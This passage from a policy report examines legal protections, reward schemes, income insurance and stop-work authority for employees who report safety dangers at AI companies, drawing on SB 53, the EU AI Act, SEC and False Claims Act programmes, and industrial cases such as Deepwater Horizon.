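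Some laws also help the employee by requiring the employer to prove that it did not retaliate. Ganz and Koch recommend California's rule, which treats a dismissal within 90 days of a protected disclosure as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has no such time limit. Once a person shows that they made a protected report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had a justified reason for its action.

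### The executive OpenAI dismissed

Outsiders can seldom apply any of these tests to a real dismissal, as the dispute over a senior safety executive at OpenAI illustrates. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had raised child-safety concerns and objected to the launch of a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT within weeks of losing her job in January 2026. OpenAI says that her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised, and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. She denies the discrimination.

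The timing fits her account and might be strong evidence of a contributing factor. But a colleague can make a genuine complaint in the same month as a policy dispute, and an employer that ignored the complaint could be breaking a different law. To choose between the accounts, a court would want facts that the public doesn't have: when the complaint arrived, who investigated it, whether the investigators had opposed her over the launch, and how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of the same thing.

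A claim like hers might also fail before a court considered the cause. An objection to sexual content does not count as a warning of catastrophe under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would protect the objection only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law, and it is unclear whether her child-safety concerns gave her that.

Safety executives may have less protection because objecting to risky products is part of their job. Lawyers call such warnings "duty speech", and Ganz and Koch point out that not every state protects it, so an employer can argue that a safety researcher or tester was merely doing the job. Courts have already required federal employees who disclose wrongdoing as part of their duties to prove "actual retaliation", which is harder to meet than the contributing-factor test, according to a Senate press release on Capitol Releases.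 California's general law expressly covers disclosures that are part of an employee's duties. SB 53's own section does not repeat those words, although it covers only people whose job involves risk.

### How often employees win

Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley claims. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial Labor Department investigation and 6.5% of appeals to the department's administrative judges.

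The lenient standard applied to these employees, but many of them lost on other parts of the claim, such as missing a 90-day deadline or working for a company that the law did not cover. Moberly also found that officials read the protections narrowly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 2010, but the Labor Department's more recent tallies show a similar pattern. Its investigators uphold only a small percentage of whistleblower complaints, and many more end in settlements.

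Because of those settlements, the share of rulings that employees win is a poor measure of how many deserved to win. Employers have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so officials are left to decide the weaker claims. Some employees get a good result by settling, but others accept a small sum because they can't afford to continue.

British law contains both a strict and a lenient test. A worker who claims unfair dismissal must show that whistleblowing was the main reason for it. For lesser harm, such as a refused promotion, it is enough that the disclosure materially influenced the employer. Retaliation can therefore be easier to prove when the employer stopped short of dismissal. Researchers at the University of Greenwich found that about 12% of the whistleblowing claims heard by employment tribunals between 2015 and 2018 succeeded. The British and American figures count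 different stages and kinds of claim, so comparing them can't show which test works better.

The effect on someone deciding whether to speak can be small. If w is the chance of winning a claim and r is the share of the loss that the award restores, the expected loss from retaliation falls from q × C to

q × C × (1 − w × r)

The engineer with a 25% chance of dismissal and a loss of 60 points if dismissed had an expected loss of 15 points. If she has a 3.6% chance of winning a retaliation claim, and winning would restore everything she lost, her expected loss falls to about 14.5 points. With the effort of reporting included, she would speak up if she thought her report had a 17.5% chance of preventing the failure, down from 18%.

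Settlements would make the improvement larger. A law may also lower q, because managers who fear a lawsuit think harder before dismissing anyone. That benefit doesn't appear in a count of claims, and nobody has measured it well enough to say whether it outweighs the poor record in court.

In AI, r may be well below 1. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. An award that covered only salary would leave out roughly $245,000 to $317,000 for each year of lost work. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably include equity, but they want the law to make this explicit. They also recommend letting foreign employees stay in the country temporarily after a dismissal, since they may otherwise have to leave before they can pursue a claim.

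### Who the AI laws cover

An AI employee's protection depends heavily on where they work and what they report.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's employee section | "Covered employees" who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | In force |
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of any law, including SB 53 | In force |
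| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| Article 87 of the EU AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Infringements of the AI Act | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Current and former employees; contractors | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, failure to respond to dangers | Pending |

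Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that removing contractors left outside testers and auditors without protection. Companies often hire these people to look for dangers.

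It is unclear even which employees qualify for protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could read the definition to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people on a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A court may eventually settle this, but an employee has to decide before then whether to speak.

Covered employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public if it arises from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers foreseeable harm, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it describes the protection as applying mostly after harm has occurred, as does a critic it quotes who thinks a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball".

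But the harm must still reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. An engineer's warning that accurately predicted the break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified, because the break-in caused too little damage.

The more useful protection may be the one that covers every employee. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking one violates state law. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports that violation to a government agency. According to LawAI, employees can also report misleading statements about a framework, or a critical safety incident that the company did not disclose. An engineer may be able to show that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, even if they cannot show that a catastrophe is likely. However, each company writes its own framework, and a vague one is harder to violate.

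Lawyers disagree about what a covered employee can win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages, injunctions and legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and a proper time limit for claims. The section of the law published on FindLaw provides for fees and injunctions but does not expressly grant damages. It preserves remedies under other laws, which may include damages.

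SB 53's provisions on injunctions are strong. A court can grant temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees, and cannot suspend the order during an appeal. The state penalties are much weaker. LawAI puts the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

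Protecting people who report also doesn't give the recipient power to act on what they report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. The law could protect an employee who reports such a danger to the attorney general, even though the office can do little about it.

### Europe, New York and Congress

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be an infringement, and reporting it may be protected. The Directive also covers reports of breaches that have not yet happened but are very likely to.

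Unlike SB 53, the Directive sets deadlines for the authorities that receive reports. Ganz and Koch note that the authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give the reporter substantive feedback within three months. They think whistleblowers are deterred mainly by the belief that nobody will act, and the deadlines address that belief directly. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Europe, but would probably find it hard to use European law against a dismissal in California.

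There is little evidence of how well the Directive protects people. Many governments missed the December 2021 deadline for putting it into national law, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five of them to pay penalties, including €34 million from Germany. Under the Directive, governments should submit any centrally available figures on reports and investigations, but they do not have to report how many retaliation claims succeed.

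In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, publicly asked workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential portal. Mondaq lists laws she could use, including a state data-security law, federal law on hacking and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act. Her office can therefore investigate and sue over some of the reported conduct, which should make a report more likely to have an effect.

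Protection against retaliation comes from New York's general whistleblower law, and her alert created no new protection. The employee must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, a condition that a worried employee could easily miss. There are exceptions, such as when danger is imminent or the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

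The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give workers in every state a standard similar to New York's. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and 22 groups later urged the responsible committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Sayidali and colleagues report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500.

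The bill would protect disclosures to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also bar agreements that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration, which can keep those disputes out of public view. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far but see gaps in it.

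Another bill could weaken the protection California employees already have. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, now before the House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. If those duties disappeared from SB 53, employees could no longer report violations of them, even if the ban on retaliation survived. But according to a November summary from one of the sponsors, the bill would let more protective state laws stand, so its effect on California is uncertain.

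### Trade secrets and bad faith

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the Assembly committee that the older laws were enough, because they already protected AI workers who reported illegal conduct, and illegality gave everyone a clear standard. They called "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective, especially in research, where experts often disagree about what is risky.

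California's expert working group had already pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. For decades, federal law has protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", which weakens the charge of vagueness. An engineer can only estimate whether an accident that hasn't happened would reach SB 53's figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so those figures are less precise in practice than they look.

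Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies also wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers". He said that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly.

That would be a serious objection if SB 53 protected leaks to the press, but it protects disclosures only to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It also exempts whistleblower reports to the attorney general from public-records requests. A government office can still leak a report or be hacked, but a competitor cannot get the report by requesting it. Even Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting public disclosure in American law, because it would be unprecedented. The EU Directive does protect it in some cases, such as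 when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

Secrecy does not explain the exclusion of contractors either, because an outside tester already knows what the company has shared. The exclusion affects only whether the tester can safely tell the authorities.

The worry about bad faith is better founded. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could make a report first, so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. Requiring reasonable cause rules out invented dangers, and the EU Directive requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports. But an opportunist may report a real danger. Ganz and Koch would protect such a person whatever the motive, with good reason, because a resentful engineer can still be right about a model.

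The employer can defend itself by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway, but the lenient standard deliberately makes this hard to prove. In the example of the copied files, the engineer won even though the judge thought it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her without her report. A legislature that adopts this standard accepts that some employees will win compensation for dismissals that would have happened anyway, in order to protect more of those who lost their jobs because they reported.

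## Does paying people for reports help?

A reward pays a whistleblower for information, whether or not the employer retaliated, whereas laws against retaliation are meant to restore what an employee has lost. In American fraud enforcement, rewards have brought in more reports and probably deterred some fraud. But the two main programmes pay whistleblowers a share of what the wrongdoer pays, and a serious danger at an AI company may not lead to a fine.

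A reward adds a term to the inequality that describes the engineer's decision. If A is the size of the award and a is her chance of receiving it, she reports when

p × V + a × A > q × C + e

The prospect of payment can persuade someone who cares little about the harm to report it. It has less effect on someone who thinks the authorities ignore reports, because these programmes pay only if a case succeeds.

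### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act dates from 1863, when contractors were cheating the Union army. It lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government, and keep part of the money:

1. The whistleblower files the suit in a federal court under seal, so the company doesn't learn of it, and gives the evidence to the Justice Department.
2. The department has 60 days to investigate. Courts often extend this, sometimes by years.
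3. The department either takes over the case or declines it. If it declines, the whistleblower may continue alone.
4. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Most companies that expect to lose settle for less.
5. The whistleblower normally receives 15–25% of the money if the department took over the case, and 25–30% if it did not.

Under the False Claims Act, if a hospital overcharged the government by $10 million and had to pay triple, a whistleblower whose case the Justice Department took over would get between $4.5 million and $7.5 million. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits under the Act in the year to September 2025, according to the department. Settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion that year, including cases the government began itself.

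This law is unusual because it lets people take the company to court themselves if their report is not acted on. Most people in that position can only look for someone else to report to.

### A share of the SEC's sanctions

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has run the other large programme since 2011. Its whistleblowers send in a tip and leave the case to the agency. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for them. If original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC announces the case and the whistleblower can apply for 10–30% of the money the agency collects.

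The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the agency chooses each award percentage. Important information, help during the investigation and use of the employer's internal reporting channel can all raise it. Taking part in the wrongdoing, delaying the report without good reason or interfering with the internal channel can lower it. If none of these last three applies and the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30%.

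| Year to September | Tips | Awards | People awarded | All money the SEC obtained in orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 18,000 | About $600 million | 68 | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | About 25,000 | $255 million | 47 | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | $158 million | 65 | $1.1 billion |

The last column comes from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) and includes cases without a whistleblower. The SEC's whistleblower programme had paid over $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024, according to the National Law Review, and payments in the following two years bring the total to over $2.4 billion. The SEC reported that by September 2022, cases built on whistleblowers' information had led to orders to pay more than $6.3 billion.

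A whistleblower can't count on an award. In the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused 275, so about 15% of those who got a final decision succeeded. Many of those refused had sent information that the SEC's staff never used. One successful claimant received nothing at the time because the SEC had not yet collected any money from the wrongdoer. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC refused all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, but it granted 65 awards over the full year.

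Awards usually come years after the tip, so an employee who reports today has to guess how heavily the agency will fine companies later. The fall in sanctions in 2026 lowers the award they can expect. Smoak (2026), who wrote *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become stingier with awards but still supports the programme.

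### Do rewards expose and deter fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In healthcare, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

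That gap suggests money matters, but healthcare differs in other ways. For instance, false bills leave records that many employees can see, while a chief executive's accounting fraud may be visible to only a few. Ganz and Koch cite a much higher figure for other industries generally, where whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. The share exposed by whistleblowers therefore depends heavily on which frauds a study counts.

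*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer to showing cause and effect by studying changes within the False Claims Act programme. Federal appeals courts each interpret the Act for their own region, and some of their rulings made suing more rewarding for whistleblowers. The paper compares suits in the affected regions with suits elsewhere. Stronger incentives led to more suits and longer government investigations. The Justice Department also took over a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlement. Both shares should have fallen if the extra money had mainly attracted worthless claims.

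A reward programme can also prevent fraud by making companies fear that their own staff will report them. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis examined four successful whistleblower suits over fraud against Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. He compared Medicare's actual spending on the disputed treatments with an estimate of what it would have spent without the suits. The suits recovered about $1.9 billion, and he estimated that deterrence saved about $18.9 billion over the first five years.

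Leder-Luis chose large suits that succeeded, so the average suit may not save ten times what it recovers. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) covers more companies. Some were already exposed to state reward laws because state pension funds owned their shares. Accounting fraud fell more among the others, which faced rewards for the first time when the SEC programme began. Both studies concern false bills or false accounts, where investigators can compare a document with the facts.

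### The British objections

In July 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. They wrote that there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. The healthcare comparison had been published four years earlier, but the stronger studies came later. The regulators also worried that rewards would undermine companies' internal reporting channels, attract malicious reports and tempt people to entrap others. They noted that the American programmes paid only a few people.

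Other British agencies, however, have since expanded rewards for reports. The competition authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels to £250,000 in 2023. In November 2025 the tax authority introduced an American-style scheme that offers 15–30% of the tax collected when a tip leads to the recovery of at least £1.5 million.

**Do rewards lead people to bypass internal channels?** Most insiders who win awards seem to go to the SEC only after someone in charge knows of the problem. About 60% of the people the SEC paid in fiscal 2021 were current or former insiders. More than 75% of these had raised the problem internally, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that the figure was above 80% in earlier years. These figures cover only people who won awards, and nobody knows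 what they would have done without the prospect of money.

The rules affect whether people report internally or go straight to the SEC. Compliance officers are normally ineligible for an SEC award, but one can qualify by reporting internally and then waiting at least 120 days before going to the agency. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the retaliation protections in the law behind the SEC programme cover only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only a manager does not have that protection.

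Paying people for reports attracts many useless ones. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025, and the same two had sent 14,000 the year before. Excluding theirs, the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, and about 15,000 in 2025. The SEC can permanently bar people who submit three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025.

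Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If g is the chance that a guilty company pays a penalty F, and i is the chance that an innocent one does, breaking the law raises a company's expected penalty by

(g − i) × F

If a guilty company has a 30% chance of a $10 million penalty and an innocent one has a 2% chance, breaking the law adds $2.8 million to a company's expected penalty. If false reports raise the innocent company's chance to 20%, this deterrent falls to $1 million, because obeying the law does less to protect a company from punishment. Careful investigators can keep the risk to innocent companies low, but they need time. Beri and Baker cite critics who say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips.

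The evidence conflicts on whether money crowds out moral motives. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report overall but reached no clear answer on crowding out. They also cite Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), who interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act. The main motives the interviewees gave were integrity, justice and altruism, although all of them stood to gain financially. They had a reason to describe themselves that way, but the interviews at least suggest that moral motives can coexist with a financial reward.

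*The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) found in survey experiments that rewards could be unnecessary or even counterproductive where people already felt a strong ethical reason to report. Many AI employees who worry about catastrophe probably feel that way, so paying them may not help. A company could also use a large reward to question a reporter's sincerity, and colleagues might believe the company.

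**Do people let the harm grow to increase their award?** A percentage award gives them a reason to, since larger frauds usually bring larger sanctions. But an employee who waits may lose the award if someone else reports first or the authorities find out. If the sanction would double in a year, waiting raises the expected award only if the chance of losing it is below 50%. In 2025 the SEC paid 48 people and reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay, so late reporting is a real problem. The figures do not distinguish employees who waited for a larger award from those who were afraid to come forward.

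Investors can sometimes recover money they lost because a tip came late, but a late warning about a dangerous model may come after the damage is permanent. An AI programme would therefore need to penalise delay more severely than the SEC does, or use awards that do not grow with the harm.

### What a share of an AI fine would be worth

SB 53 offers no reward. If California copied the SEC's percentages, an employee whose report led to the law's maximum penalty for one violation would receive:

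10% × $1 million = $100,000

30% × $1 million = $300,000

Whether paying people for reports helps is a hypothetical question unless the law offers an award. Even then, a single violation would not qualify for one under the SEC's rule, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million.

By the figures Ganz and Koch cite for engineers at Anthropic, the award would equal two to six and a half months of median pay. It would be smaller still relative to the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI. A 30% award would match that amount only if the fine reached about $6.7 million, and a 10% award only if it reached $20 million.

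Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 10–30% of the fine if fines are too small for that share to attract them. Even the whole $1 million fine under SB 53 would be half of what Kokotajlo risked, so no percentage of it is enough. They also warn against paying more than the fine, because a company and an employee could then agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the award and split the profit.

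European fines could support much larger awards. The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with annual turnover of $5 billion, that would be $150 million, and an award of 10–30% of the fine would be $15 million to $45 million. The EU offers no such award either. Ganz and Koch want American fines for retaliation to depend on revenue and the employee to receive double back pay, but they do not recommend rewards.

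Larger fines also don't increase the reward for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. If the break-in at Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as California's emergency office said, the company would have faced no penalty for failing to report it, and an employee who told the authorities would have had no share to claim. An employee who showed that the company had broken its own published safety framework would have a better chance of a reward, because SB 53 penalises that.

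Some AI employees may already qualify for awards under the fraud programmes. The SEC could take action against a company that lies to investors about its safety testing, and a company that sells a model to the government with false claims about its security could face a suit under the False Claims Act. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to such awards. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. These programmes would reward evidence that a company had lied about a danger, but not evidence of a danger it had described honestly or never mentioned to investors or the government.

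### Fixed awards and income insurance

An agency could offer a fixed award that does not depend on a fine. It could promise, say, $1 million for the first credible report that a company's monitoring of its most capable model had stopped working, whether or not the failure was illegal. The amount would not rise with the damage, so nobody would gain by waiting to report. Because the failure might be legal, the agency could not rely on a court's finding that someone broke the law, and would need its own experts to decide which reports deserved payment.

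A fixed award could also tempt an engineer to disable a monitor and then report it. Excluding anyone who helped cause the problem would prevent this, but it would also exclude people who report their own honest mistakes, and a just culture is supposed to encourage those reports. Reducing awards for culpable people, as the SEC did four times in 2025, would be better than excluding them completely.

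Income insurance would instead pay reporters who lose their jobs. The table compares the options for an engineer who earns $557,000 a year and thinks she has a 25% chance of losing her job for reporting. If that happens, she expects to go two years without pay, a loss of $1,114,000. For the awards, the table uses the SEC's 15% success rate from 2025. That rate and her other odds are only illustrative.

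| Payment | Average payment per report | Her average loss after payment | Her loss if she is out of work and wins no award |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $279,000 | $1,114,000 |
| 30% of a $1 million fine | $45,000 | $234,000 | $1,114,000 |
| Fixed award of $1 million | $150,000 | $129,000 | $1,114,000 |
| Insurance for 80% of lost pay | $223,000 | $56,000 | $223,000 |

The insurance costs the most per report in this example, but a fixed award with the same average cost (about $1.5 million) would still leave her with nothing if she lost her job and her claim failed. Someone with a mortgage, or a visa that depends on the job, may care more about that outcome than about the average. Insurance also seems less likely to crowd out moral motives, because it offers no profit.

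Insurance also has problems. If the insurer demands proof of retaliation, the engineer has to show that the report led to the job loss, which is where many lawsuits fail, and has to live without pay during the dispute. If it pays anyone who loses a job soon after reporting, employees who expect to be dismissed will hurry to report something. Requiring a reasonable belief in the danger would exclude the weakest claims, and covering 80% of pay leaves the employee with some of the loss. The insurer would also have to value shares in a private company, which may be worth far more or far less two years later.

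For AI safety, insurance looks like the better starting point, along with fixed awards for reporting a few kinds of failure that an agency can verify, because the people best placed to report already have strong reasons to care and many have a lot to lose. No government has tried this combination for AI, so the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives and on evidence from fraud reporting. Neither payment would give the recipient of a report the power to act on a danger that is legal.

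## Who should be able to stop the work?

A report leaves the decision to its recipient, and the work usually continues in the meantime. Some industries also give workers stop authority, a recognised power to halt work without permission if they believe it is unsafe. Car factories, oil rigs and building sites often give it to everyone. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had this authority in 2010 but continued the job that destroyed their rig.

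### From advice to veto

An individual can hold at least five powers over dangerous work. The table ranks them by how much one person can do against the wishes of the manager in charge.

| Power | What the person can do | What happens if the manager disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion before the decision | Work continues |
| Escalate | Take the concern to someone above the manager | Work continues unless the senior person intervenes |
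| Refuse | Decline to do their own part | Work continues if someone else will do it |
| Pause | Halt everyone's work for a limited time | Work waits for a review |
| Veto | Block the work until they consent | Work does not happen |

A refusal is more likely to stop the work when the person refusing is hard to replace. An engineer who is the only one who knows how to run a company's training cluster can stop a training run by refusing to work on it, whereas a foreman on an oil platform can replace a welder who refuses. Someone who advises or escalates can also ask for the disagreement to be recorded, but that doesn't change the decision.

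A pause and a veto both stop everyone's work, but a person with a veto also decides when it resumes. After a pause, somebody else makes that decision.

### Toyota's cord

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a problem pulls a rope beside the line. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes the company's account of what happens next. A lamp lights on a signboard, and a supervisor rushes to the station it indicates. The line keeps moving until it reaches a fixed position, which gives the supervisor time to help and keeps the parts of the factory synchronized if the line does stop. If the worker and supervisor solve the problem before then, the line does not stop.

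Toyota UK Magazine's *Andon* says that every employee may stop the line. A reader commented that the website of Toyota's Kentucky plant called the cord an alert system and denied that it was a line stop. The two descriptions are compatible because pulling the cord starts a countdown, and the line stops at the end of it unless someone has dealt with the problem. The worker needs no permission to pull the cord, and a supervisor can't keep the line running by ignoring the call.

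Quick help is expensive because it requires many team leaders. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a visit to a factory with about one team leader for every eight workers. Workers pulled the cords almost constantly, but the visitors saw the line stop only once. According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026), Toyota keeps team leaders free enough to respond, and they are supposed to investigate the causes of earlier calls when nobody is calling.

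These accounts come from Toyota and its admirers, and they describe how the cord works without measuring how much it improves safety. The cord also suits car assembly unusually well. Small faults are frequent and visible, so workers practice pulling the cord every day and see what happens when they do. An oil worker may never have stopped a job before the day when stopping one matters.

### Why nobody stopped the Deepwater Horizon

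On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, reports in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) that the explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17. A government panel concluded that the central cause was the failure of a cement barrier in the well, according to the Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*.

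That evening, the crew had run a negative pressure test, in which workers lower the pressure inside a well and watch whether fluid from the surrounding rock flows in. The pressure in the drill pipe rose when it should have stayed low, which suggested a leak. The crew settled on a harmless explanation for the reading and treated the test as a success.

The Hill's *Gulf spill investigators wonder why rig workers didn’t raise alarm over test* reports that investigators told the presidential commission on the spill they had found no evidence that anyone from BP, the well's operator, or Transocean, the rig's owner, had alerted officials onshore to concerns about the test. "None of these men out on the rig wanted to die," one investigator said. There were no industry or federal guidelines for interpreting such a test.

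Joseph Keith, a technician who monitored gas levels on the rig, had been uncomfortable with how the crew was moving drilling fluid in the hours before the blast. He told federal investigators that he never considered using his authority to stop work, according to MarineLink. He thought BP's wellsite leader and the engineers in charge of the fluid were better placed to judge. But BP's leaders on the rig had accepted the pressure test.

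*Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), by the offshore regulator BOEMRE, lists the crew's failure to stop work after "multiple hazards and warnings" as a contributing cause, as The Journalist's Resource notes. That is accurate but explains little about why the crew kept working. People who believe that a test has passed, or that somebody nearby understands it better, have no reason to use their authority to stop the work.

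After the blowout, federal rules required offshore operators to give all personnel "the responsibility and authority" to stop work when danger is imminent. The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) finds that BP and Transocean already had similar programmes, which lacked adequate protection for workers. It also faults the rule for making stopping a responsibility, because a company can then blame a worker after an accident for failing to stop. A worker who risks criticism for stopping and blame for carrying on may prefer not to look too closely for danger.

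The board also objects to the word "imminent". Offshore safety depends on several barriers, so that if one fails, another still holds. Losing a critical barrier should justify a stop even when no explosion is imminent. On the Deepwater Horizon, drilling fluid spilled onto the rig floor about ten minutes before the first explosion, and by then stopping work could no longer prevent a blowout. The pressure test had given the crew a reason to stop while there was still time.

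Of the 126 people aboard the Deepwater Horizon, 118 worked for contractors. A contractor who stops a job delays a customer, who can ask for someone else next time. All 24 people on a Black Elk Energy platform were contractors when an explosion killed three workers there in 2012. Investigators found that contractors had kept working because they feared losing their jobs.

Guaranteeing those workers their jobs might have removed the fear, but the Deepwater Horizon's crew would still have needed to know how to read a pressure test. British and Norwegian rules address the problem of blame. In Britain, the whole offshore workforce, including contractors, can elect safety representatives, who have no duty to use their powers. A Norwegian safety representative can halt work and is not liable for what the halt costs the company.

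### What makes stopping easier

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with liquefied petroleum gas workers in various roles. They asked why people stop unsafe work, what makes it hard and what helps. They concluded that stopping depends on the circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness.

According to the summary in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), a written procedure or stop-work policy helped workers stop because they could point to it as the reason. Support from managers and the team also helped, while fear of other people's reactions and disagreement about the risk made stopping harder. A worker's experience, credibility and job security mattered too. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* adds that some workers hold back because they know another department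 will have to speed up to make up for lost production.

Focus groups record what people say about stopping work, which may differ from what they do. David Provan, one of Weber's co-authors, acknowledged in The Safety of Work episode *How are stop work decisions made?* that the team never observed anyone making a stop-work decision.

For a study with his co-authors, Havinga spent three months at an Australian water company and went out with six repair crews to observe when they stopped work. He counted a job as stopped if a crew at least considered not finishing it at the assigned time with its usual members. By that definition, crews stopped work on more than half of the days he observed. On almost half of their jobs, workers who travelled alone handed at least part of the work to another crew.

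The crews handed over a job because another crew had better equipment or more people, or because the repair would outlast their shift. They did not regard this as brave, or even as a safety decision. The dispatchers expected some jobs to come back and did not ask for a justification. By contrast, a crew stopped because of a safety checklist only once, for a job inside a railway corridor that required a railway observer. All but one of the crews said at least one item on a checklist was impossible to satisfy. They ignored such items because the next crew would face the same obstacle.

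Havinga and colleagues therefore recommend giving workers another way to get the job done, instead of relying on assertiveness training or policies that permit them to stop. Their definition of stopping includes a crew that put off a repair to avoid cutting off customers' water around dinner time, which makes stopping look easier than it is in an emergency. At the Macondo well, for example, no second crew was waiting to take over. But many dangerous decisions begin as ordinary ones, and a worker who can hand over a doubtful job early may never have to decide whether to stop in an emergency.

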